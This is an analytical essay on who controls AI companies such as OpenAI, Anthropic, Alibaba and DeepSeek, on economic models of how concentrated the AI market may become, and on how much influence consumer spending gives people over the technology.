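OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and investors elected none of its members. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to him and to any employees who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2026). Altman had his job back four days after the dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

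OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it couldn't make employees work for his successor. The company depended on its researchers and engineers, and Microsoft already had the computers to run OpenAI's technology and a licence to use it. Many employees also had money at stake because they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors might have abandoned that deal if Altman had stayed away. In Hirschman's terms, the employees had a strong voice because they could plausibly exit together.

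The crisis's implications for safety are less clear. Fortune reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, while an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, according to Stokel-Walker. The board also gave its staff very little explanation. Directors who refused to release a model and published evidence that it was dangerous might have kept more of the company on their side. Still, the episode makes it hard to believe that four trust-appointed directors at Anthropic could remove a popular chief executive with their votes alone. Anthropic's rules give employees a formal part in overruling the trust, which may codify a form of the power that OpenAI's employees used without such rules.

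OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the reorganisation and negotiated conditions. Under a memorandum with California, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

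On paper, these powers are stronger than those of Anthropic's trustees, but many of the same people sit on both of OpenAI's boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she doubted that directors who sit on both boards could ignore the potential profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has a seat on the foundation's board but not on the commercial one, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends commercial board meetings without a vote.

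Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group gives its advice. The committee has to step in to change the result, and doing so could set it against the executives, employees and investors who defeated the board in 2023.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Chinese state

At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership may nominate a simple majority of the board. The partners elect new partners themselves. Shareholders vote on the board nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Taking this right away would require 95% of the votes cast. Like Anthropic's trustees, the partners can keep choosing most of the board without owning most of the company.

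DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of the company in 2024 through other companies, well above the two-thirds that Chinese law requires to change a company's articles.

The Chinese state has powers over both companies that don't depend on owning their shares, so their charters don't fully show who controls them. Since August 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. State funds have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of some technology companies. These stakes are called golden shares because they bring more influence than their size suggests. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, such a stake in the main Chinese subsidiary came with one of three board seats. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two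 days before trading was due to start, and Jack Ma's control of Ant's votes gave him no way to prevent it.

### What insulation from investors protects

Anthropic defends its structure as protection for its mission. Its prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission and warns investors that decisions made for the mission may reduce the value of their shares. Investors who wanted quick returns might otherwise press the company to release a model early or cut spending on safety research. Anthropic has given up revenue by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and by choosing not to build image and video generators. But it made those decisions before Class F existed, so they are evidence of what the founders wanted, not of what the new share has achieved.

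Investors have not obviously lost money by accepting this sort of control. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, which could explain much of the difference. Shareholder returns are also weak evidence of whether a company kept to a public mission.

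The same insulation protects a controller from shareholders who want more caution. At Meta, activist investors spent years raising children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to a Reuters story on Ya Libnan. Supervoting shares protect whatever their holders want to do. Whether that helps the public depends on the holders, and outsiders cannot easily replace them if they change their minds.

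Some lawyers object, on investors' behalf, to boards that pursue a mission and answer to nobody. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it left the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling pension holdings in Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the directors could do as they liked, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". In 2022 Unilever bypassed the board by selling its Israeli ice-cream business to a local licensee.

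Users and citizens complain instead that they elect nobody at any of these companies. At most seven founders and five trustees normally elect Anthropic's whole board. OpenAI's foundation directors choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Popular AI observes that buying a share or a subscription leaves largely the same people making decisions about Claude. For this reason, some reformers propose giving the public an ownership stake with real votes. The closest thing to an elected check in any of these arrangements is the pair of state attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI, and only voters in California and Delaware elect them.

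Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh the interests of people the company's conduct affects, but Delaware law gives those people neither a vote nor the right to sue if the directors ignore them. At a listed company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce that duty.

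## Economic models of why AI suppliers may be few

The number of developers the AI market can support limits a dissatisfied user's alternatives. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), an analysis that later economists often start from, Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition and several forces that could end it.

The market changed a good deal while the paper was being written. The paper's first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead and OpenAI as taking most of the revenue. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4.

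### Training costs and the size of the market

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and then pays comparatively little for each answer. A training cost of $1 billion works out to $100 per customer with ten million customers and $1 per customer with a billion. The developer with the most customers therefore tends to have the lowest average cost. The same model can write code and plan holidays, so its developer can also spread the training cost across many industries.

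Training a model is profitable only if the markup on each use, multiplied by the expected number of uses, covers the training cost. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) expresses this condition as a formula. Each additional competitor lowers the markup and takes some of the other firms' uses, so at some point another entrant would lose money.

Augustin Cournot's model of 1838 shows where that point lies. Suppose the price is P = a − Q when customers buy a total quantity Q, and n identical firms each decide how much to sell. Each firm pays F for training and c for every unit it serves. When no firm can gain by changing its output, each sells (a − c)/(n + 1) units, at a markup of the same size, and earns

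((a − c)/(n + 1))² − F.

Let a − c be 100 and the training cost F be 400. Four firms each earn (100/5)² = 400 before paying for training, so they just break even. With a fifth firm, each would earn about 278 and lose money. If F rises to 1,600, only one firm survives, because two would each earn about 1,111. If a − c then doubles to 200, four firms can survive again, since (200/5)² = 1,600.

The number of firms therefore depends on whether training costs or demand grows faster. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would, and recent figures suggest the two are growing at nearly the same rate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Figures in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) show revenue growing about threefold a year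 at OpenAI and 4.5-fold at Anthropic. If the profit available in the example grew at either firm's rate while F grew 3.5-fold, a market with room for four firms would have room for three or four a year later.

This comparison is rough because the cost of the final run leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and revenue is not profit. Demand may also slow. American firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they expected to spend $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up about 50% from $1,358 in 2025. Developers can therefore keep tripling their revenue only by taking a larger share of these budgets or finding other buyers.

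Developers also spend in the hope of later sales. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic covered their costs in 2025 depends on how quickly a model loses its value. Zhang and colleagues estimate that neither company's revenue, minus the cost of running its models, covered the value those models lost. At the slower rates that official statisticians use for software, both companies more than covered their costs. As long as investors cover the losses, more firms can survive than Cournot's model allows.

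The example also treats F as given, but developers choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that when buyers strongly prefer the better product, firms respond to a bigger market by spending more on quality, so the number of firms may not rise with demand. AI buyers seem to have this preference. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in ability multiplies a model's share of use by about 15.

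*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models AI pricing under an assumed monopoly, so it cannot show whether a monopoly would emerge. It also assumes that each further gain in quality adds less to what buyers will pay. Sutton's argument would be stronger if the best AI model were instead worth disproportionately more to buyers than the next best.

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) models how an industry becomes concentrated over time. In the model, many firms enter a new industry, a few grow large through innovation, and most of the others leave. A market with many firms today could therefore become concentrated later.

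The shakeout has not happened so far. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Some of these sell cheap models, so fewer than eight compete for the hardest work. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) also finds that more developers are close to the best performance and that use is spread more widely among them. The fixed-cost argument would be wrong if this continued for years while training costs outgrew revenue and investors did not cover the difference. For now, investors' money makes the evidence hard to interpret.

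### Users' data, scarce chips and scarce staff

Search engines and social networks also began with many competitors. Korinek and Vipra attribute the later concentration of these markets to economies of scale, users' reluctance to switch, network effects and learning from users' data. Network effects are weaker for chatbots, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a neighbour joins.

Learning from user data could still favour the leading firm, if more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. The strength of this loop depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if the value falls fast enough, and they doubt that user data is the main source of improvement. Google repeatedly passed OpenAI on Epoch AI's index of ability despite OpenAI's large user base, which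 is evidence against a strong loop.

Newcomers also need data to train a first model. By 2024, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a developer starting now has access to less of the web than OpenAI had. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that newcomers can get what they need from open collections and commercial sellers. They can also generate training text with another model, which makes data less of an obstacle but takes more computing, and chips are scarce.

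Companies that bought chips early may be able to undercut those that buy now. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) compares the cost of moving a petabyte of data through a chip's memory, which is a large part of the work of running a model. A newcomer buying top Nvidia hardware in 2026 pays about $0.174, while a company using older H100 chips it has already paid for spends about $0.054. The company with the older chips could charge $0.10 and make a profit, but the newcomer would lose money at that price.

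This strategy works only if the owners of old chips have enough of them to serve the whole market. If they don't, customers must also pay for new hardware, and its higher cost sets the price. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, which suggests that capacity was short and that nobody was holding prices down to keep rivals out. The strategy would be more plausible if there were a glut of chips.

Korinek and Vipra argue that skilled researchers like to work at firms with plenty of chips, so newcomers have to pay a premium to hire them from the leaders. Epoch AI reports that even Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered enormous pay and hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to recruit. But researchers also take knowledge with them when they leave, as Anthropic's founders did. And xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, so in 2024 a newcomer with enough money could still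 get both the staff and the chips.

### Owning several stages of the supply chain

A company that owns data centres and also trains models could refuse to rent chips to rival developers, or charge them more. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and already building its own models, could "strangle OpenAI". Acquisitions can also remove rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its founders, and paid $650 million for a licence.

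Joint ownership can also lower prices. In the earlier example with a − c at 100, suppose one company has a monopoly on computing and another on models. The computing company adds 50 to its cost, the model company adds 25 more, and customers pay c + 75. A single company owning both would charge c + 50 and earn more, because it would sell twice as much. If rivals could enter either stage, though, the merger might make entry harder and so cost customers more than it saved them.

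Microsoft did not use its control of computing capacity to cripple OpenAI, which has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, among others. These deals, like xAI's with Anthropic, suggest that owners of computing capacity would often rather rent it to a competitor than weaken that competitor, at least while the competitor can rent elsewhere. The OECD worries about subtler forms of exclusion, such as bundling AI with existing products or giving favoured companies early access to the strongest models. A competition authority could settle whether a cloud company disadvantages competitors by comparing the prices and waiting times it gives outside developers with those it gives its own laboratory.

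### Copying, open weights and cheaper training

A follower can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by reading published research, starting from an open-weight model, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). It also benefits from better training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, matching a year-old model takes about a third of the original computing.

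F therefore falls for last year's level of ability but rises for this year's, and the free-entry example gives a different answer for each. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where the number of developers selling closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number offering open models reached 75.

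In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train the same small model, which had 32 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the model solved 47% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. With distillation, which here meant training on examples from DeepSeek's much larger model R1, it solved 73%.

People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included AI-written text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

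Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. The Chinese developers also needed a capable base model and training methods of their own, some of which they have published. The lag of a few months between closed and open models is consistent with distillation, which can begin only once the stronger model exists, but it is equally consistent with ordinary imitation. A developer could measure the effect of distillation by training two otherwise identical models, one with American outputs and one without. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it seems reasonable to assume that distillation helps, but by an unknown amount.

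If copying became too easy, leading firms would have less reason to pay for training. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) that competition pushes the price of anything copyable towards zero, so its producers need secrecy or market power to earn a return. AI laboratories have become more secretive. Korinek and Vipra note that most shared their research quite freely before ChatGPT.

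*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that chooses how open to be, knowing that openness makes it easier for a later rival to enter the market. If entry is cheap, secrecy cannot keep the rival out. If entry costs a moderate amount, the developer reveals little enough to make entry unprofitable, then charges the monopoly price. If entry is very expensive, the developer can be fully open without attracting a rival. The result depends on the rival learning mainly from that one developer, so one company's secrecy would matter much less if rivals could learn from dozens of other open models.

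Open models put most pressure on the cheaper end of the market. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which customers with low-value tasks switch to an open model, those with high-value tasks stay with the closed one, and the closed developer cuts prices for those in between. Use on OpenRouter looked similar in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of equal measured ability but handled under 30% of the text. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that closed models did the high-value work. This account would be refuted if a large share of valuable coding work moved to newer open models such as Kimi K3, but the 2025 data are too old to show whether that has happened.

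### Few sellers, and sellers who can dictate terms

Two firms can be enough for fierce competition. If both sell the same product and customers always choose the cheaper one, each undercuts the other until the price falls to marginal cost, a result known as Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to this, because prices seemed barely to cover the cost of running the models.

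Such competition is hard to sustain when firms have training costs to recover. With a − c at 100 and F at 400, two Bertrand competitors would each lose 400. If one left the market, the other could charge c + 50 and make a profit of 2,100. Very low prices today may therefore lead to fewer sellers later, unless the products differ enough for each firm to keep some customers at a higher price.

AI models now seem to differ enough to keep competition from driving prices down to cost. Zhang and colleagues report gross margins of 40% to 80%, well above what Bertrand competition would allow. The price of a given level of ability still falls by about 70% a year, mostly because new models offer more for the money, as sellers rarely cut the prices of existing ones. A frontier model loses 96% of its revenue share within a year of its launch period, and newer models from rivals take about four-fifths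 of what it loses. A developer with few competitors and a healthy margin can therefore still lose its customers if it stops improving its models.

A seller can dictate terms when its customers would stay despite a price rise or an unwelcome rule change. OpenRouter's customers can leave unusually easily, so Zhang and colleagues' results apply less to a bank that has spent a year testing one model. Using several suppliers may protect customers less than it seems. By mid-2025, about half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used more than one model, but most of those gave over 90% of their work to a single model.

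Sellers have sometimes raised a model's price once customers were using it. Google did so with Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek with V4 Flash in August 2026, both after a promotional launch price. DeepSeek's customers could look for another company to run the same model for less, because its weights are open, while Google's had to pay the new price or change models.

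## How consumer spending steers technology, and why its pull could weaken

Customers who can leave hold prices down. Over time, their spending also affects what firms invent, which gives consumers some say in where a technology goes.

### Invention follows paying demand

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, firms look for inventions that use less of it. High wages, for example, make labour-saving machines more profitable to invent. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1966 Jacob Schmookler applied a similar idea to customers. He found that when sales of railway equipment rose or fell in America, patents on that equipment did the same, usually a little later.

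In Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, which he set out around 2002, inventors favor the markets that promise more profit. A larger market lets them sell more copies, and a higher price lets them earn more on each one. Suppose a software firm can afford to build only one of two tools, which cost the same to develop. Ten million households would each pay $5 for the first, for a total of $50 million, and a hundred thousand companies would each pay $300 for the second, for a total of $30 million. The firm builds the household tool. If the companies would each pay $1,000, for a total of $100 million, the firm builds their tool instead, even though the households want theirs as much as before.

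Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested the theory on medicines in 2004. As the large postwar generation aged, the market grew for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that the young take. Drug companies did not cause that change, so it works much like an experiment. A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The result may apply only partly to AI, because a drug treats one condition while a single model serves many markets. But developers still choose which skills to improve first, and strong sales give them a reason to favor coding.

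Consumers influence technology in proportion to what they spend, so people with little money have little influence. Of 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999, only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which mostly affect poor people.

AI revenue is just as uneven. Anthropic's individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, so one subscriber on the most expensive plan brings in as much as ten on the cheapest. Only 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are paying subscribers, 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) reports. Advertising was bringing in nearly $1 billion a year by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. That is less than a dollar a year for each user who doesn't pay, compared with $240 from a $20-a-month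 subscriber. The advertising business was only six months old, so the gap may narrow.

### How much revenue consumers supply

When consumers leave, the share of revenue a developer loses is the share that consumers supply multiplied by the share of their spending they withdraw. If consumers supply 30% of revenue and withdraw 10% of their spending, revenue falls by 3%.

Consumers' share of OpenAI's revenue has shrunk quickly. In October 2024, finance chief Sarah Friar said consumer subscriptions made up roughly 75% of the business, Gulf News reported. She later told shareholders that consumers provided 60% of revenue and businesses 40% at the start of 2026, and that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue by August, months ahead of plan. At Anthropic, subscriptions of all kinds made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's reading of its prospectus.

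| Case | Consumers' share of revenue | Fall in revenue if a tenth of consumer spending leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 30% | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | About 75% | About 7.5% |
| OpenAI, start of 2026 | 60% | 6% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Under 50% | Under 5% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | Probably under 21% | Probably under 2.1% |

Anthropic's true consumer share is probably lower than 21% because companies buy some of those subscriptions for their staff. Some individuals also pay extra for use beyond their plan, which Anthropic counts separately, and this raises the consumer share slightly. PitchBook (2026) puts business customers at 80% of the company's revenue, which leaves at most about 20% for consumers.

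How much a 5% loss of revenue mattered could depend on when it came. OpenAI's revenue grew by 20% in July 2026, fast enough to replace such a loss in little more than a week. At the end of November, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Losing another $2.5 billion then, with a stock market listing planned for 2027, would have been much harder to dismiss.

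How much profit a developer loses when consumers cancel their subscriptions also depends on whether it has spare computing capacity. When chips are scarce, it can sell the freed capacity to a business, perhaps for more money. If it already has idle chips, it still pays for them, so nearly the whole subscription price comes out of its profit. Consumers therefore have more leverage in a glut of chips than in the shortage of 2026.

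A few large buyers have far more influence. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while some 40 million small customers supplied 26% over a slightly different period. On average, each of the five brought in as much revenue as nearly eight million small customers. If one of the five switched suppliers, Anthropic would lose more than twice as much revenue as it would if consumers cut their spending by a tenth.

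These numbers understate consumers' pull in one respect, because businesses have customers too. A bank that buys an AI service will change it if account holders close their accounts. This conveys customers' views about slow or rude service much better than their views about AI, since few people choose a bank by which model it uses. Employees may have more effect, because people who like a chatbot at home may ask their employer to buy it. More than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

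In a memo of December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the main measure of success. Discounting counts later income for less, so at a rate of 20% a year, $100 that a free user might spend in three years counts as $58 today. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build first for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability", as quoted by Neely (2026) in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*. Neely, who advises companies, reads this as a change in who the product is for. That seems fair for the order in which OpenAI builds new features, but the free and cheap versions stay under the memo, and OpenAI still plans to add users.

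Governments also buy from AI companies, and they spend tax money to do it. A taxpayer who dislikes one of these contracts can't withhold their share of the payment and has to rely on politics.

### Investors who pay before customers do

A company with patient investors can disappoint its current customers for longer. OpenAI took in just over $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Customers therefore covered roughly half of its operating costs of about $21 billion. If consumers still supplied less than half of the revenue, they covered less than a quarter of those costs.

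Investors care about future customers, however, and can lose patience. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, Constantin reports. Under that pressure, it shifted its focus to revenue. Scarcer funding made it depend more on customers, but mainly on those who could pay soon.

The argument fits Anthropic poorly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss that quarter, but Sacra puts the loss at only $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its customers, who weren't mostly consumers, were roughly paying for its operations.

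### Memory, delegated shopping and reserved models

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses or has to redo when changing supplier. Suppose someone expects to use an assistant for two years, and a rival's would be worth $5 a month more to them, a gain of $120. Moving would take eight hours of explaining preferences, copying files and reconnecting a calendar and email. If the user values an hour at $20, the move costs $160, so they stay. The current supplier could let its service become worth $6 a month less than the rival's and still keep that user.

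Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that firms whose customers find it hard to switch tend to offer bargains to newcomers and charge more once people have settled in. Easier switching can lower prices. American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed telephone company, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then cut their prices.

AI assistants are gaining features that could make it harder to switch to a competitor. Claude keeps a memory of its user, stores projects and reusable instructions, and connects to other software. But Anthropic's Model Context Protocol makes switching easier, because it is a standard way to connect AI systems to tools, so a company needn't rebuild every connection for a new model. 卜's *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese digest of an interview, reports Brockman as saying that OpenAI's Astra model can operate ordinary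 software without a special connection. If so, connected tools may become less of a barrier to switching over time, and personal memory may matter more.

Sacra describes businesses moving work between OpenAI and Anthropic as each releases better models. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Such firms keep their own records and only send requests to a model, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what someone with three years of conversations in ChatGPT would do. A developer could measure how much stored memory keeps people from leaving by offering a random half of its users a one-click transfer to another service and comparing how many leave from each half.

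Delegating shopping to AI assistants would also weaken consumers' pull. Someone who asks an assistant to buy a vacuum cleaner may never see the alternatives it rejected. Manufacturers then have reason to design and advertise products to rank well with the assistant, and its developer has reason to favour sellers who pay. But an assistant that served its user's interests could make consumers more powerful. It could read the contract terms that most people skip and move its user to a better electricity tariff every month. Which effect is stronger depends largely on who pays the developer and whether users can check the assistant's recommendations.

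Consumers also can't influence a product through their spending if they aren't allowed to buy it. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The public can use Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but different safeguards. Anthropic restricts Mythos because of what people could do with it, so the restriction may well make consumers safer. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that access to the best systems could become very limited if AI grows more dangerous or the market less competitive. Sales of the strongest models would then show developers what a few approved institutions want, but not what anyone else would have done with them.

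### Gradual disempowerment and the shrinking wage

Consumers can steer technology through their spending only if they have money to spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if AI does most of the work people are now paid to do. It argues that economies have served people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer firms through strikes, boycotts and ethical purchases. More importantly, it argues, firms have needed people as workers and customers, and the wages firms paid came back to them as spending.

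Farmers, shippers and baristas, for example, supply coffee mostly for their own gain, and a coffee drinker can buy it because other people pay for the drinker's work. If AI replaced that work, the drinker would lose the wage, and the coffee trade would have less reason to serve them. Firms that kept people in charge out of principle would tend to lose to cheaper and faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

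In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. If total income rose from 100 to 300 while wages rose from 60 to 90, workers could buy 50% more, but their share of income would fall from 60% to 30%, and firms would increasingly cater to other buyers. In the more severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

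Despite a common objection, firms could profit even if most people couldn't afford their products, because they can sell to wealthy owners and to one another. Anthropic, for example, has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and its suppliers can be paid without any household buying a chatbot subscription. But Anthropic eventually needs revenue too, so this spending can't continue indefinitely without final buyers of some kind.

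A better objection is that consumer spending could survive the loss of wages if households held shares in AI companies, or if governments taxed the profits and paid everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and treat it as one way their milder outcome could arise. They doubt that such payments would preserve people's influence, because the recipients would no longer be needed. Whether voters could keep the payments in place depends on politics as much as economics.

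*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and power grids depend on the institutions that decay in the scenario. An interruption might preserve people's bargaining power, but it might also be a collapse that leaves them worse off.

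The timing is the hardest part of the argument to test. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then fall before machines can do everything, so rising wages today would fit both their account and a much more optimistic one.

Workers' share of income is more informative. In recent years, employees' pay and benefits have made up roughly half of American gross domestic income.

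This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for the past century, so the ten-point gap doesn't mean that workers have lost that much. Their figure counts part of the income of the self-employed as pay for work, while the lower one leaves it out. Gross income also includes the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, so buying many short-lived computer chips can lower the labour share even if the split of the remaining income hasn't changed. Employees' share did fall from about 58% around 1970, but most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have caused most of it.

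American consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, well above employees' share of income, because people spend pensions, dividends, benefits and earnings from self-employment as well as wages. Consumers' pull on technology therefore depends on how much households as a whole can spend and how evenly that spending power is spread. Many people could lose influence while total consumer spending held up, if more of it came from the rich.

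### Cheap, useful and open to rivals

Consumers have benefited a lot from AI so far. Over a billion people a week use ChatGPT without paying, and 300 million a week ask it about their health, by Brockman's count. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI provided American users with $97 billion in total benefits in 2024, based on how much people would need to be paid to give it up for a month. People answer such questions imprecisely, but the benefit is large unless the estimate is far too high.

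Competition has also brought prices down. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Friar told OpenAI's shareholders that companies had stopped spending on AI without a limit and now looked at the cost of a given amount of intelligence. OpenAI responded with lower prices and a more efficient model. Demand steered development here much as the theory predicts, though it came from business customers.

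Consumers can choose between AI companies' approaches as well as their prices. After OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude free of them. ChatGPT also competes with Google's Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. Users who dislike advertisements in an assistant can switch, so OpenAI has to consider how many it would lose by adding more. Anthropic's promise is easier to keep because most of its revenue comes from businesses, which suggests that consumers sometimes benefit when a company doesn't rely on them for most of its income.

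Small firms may gain most, since a shop with three employees can now get help with contracts, bookkeeping or a website that only larger companies could once afford. The evidence that this raises their profits is mixed. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp and found no clear average effect. Businesses that had been doing well gained about 15%, while those that had been doing badly lost about 8%, perhaps because the weaker ones asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might do better.

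80,000 Hours suggests that if competition stays strong, universal access to ever better models could even out differences in ability between people. Ordinary people would then have more power to get things done, whatever happened to their share of developers' revenue.

### Being well served and having influence

People can get AI products they value at a good price and still have no influence over the technology's direction. They have influence when developers would do something different if people wanted something different. A large benefit can even weaken their position, because the more someone would miss a product, the less credible their threat to stop using it, unless a rival offers much the same.

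Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, similarly distinguishes the freedom to choose among options on a screen from influence over which options appear there. Daly runs a project that builds decentralised digital infrastructure and so has an interest in the remedy, but the distinction does not depend on that remedy.

A subscription also pays for many of a company's decisions at once. Someone who pays Anthropic $20 a month because Claude writes good code helps finance its safety research, its data centres and its next model, and can't pay for one without the others. Consumers' spending influences companies most on features that differ between rival products, such as price or advertising, and, as Hirschman saw, has little effect on choices that all sellers make the same way.

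The pace of development is probably the most important of these. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company has made AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. Consumers do want better models, and their spending helps fund that plan. But a customer who would happily wait two more years for the next model in return for more testing can't get that delay from any leading developer. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic says it won't slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

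## Arguments about extreme concentration, and whether wide access would be safer

People who can't use money to change what an AI company does can still vote, strike, resign or refuse an order. The gravest warnings about AI concern a future in which none of this would work, because the people in charge could stay in charge without anyone else's cooperation.

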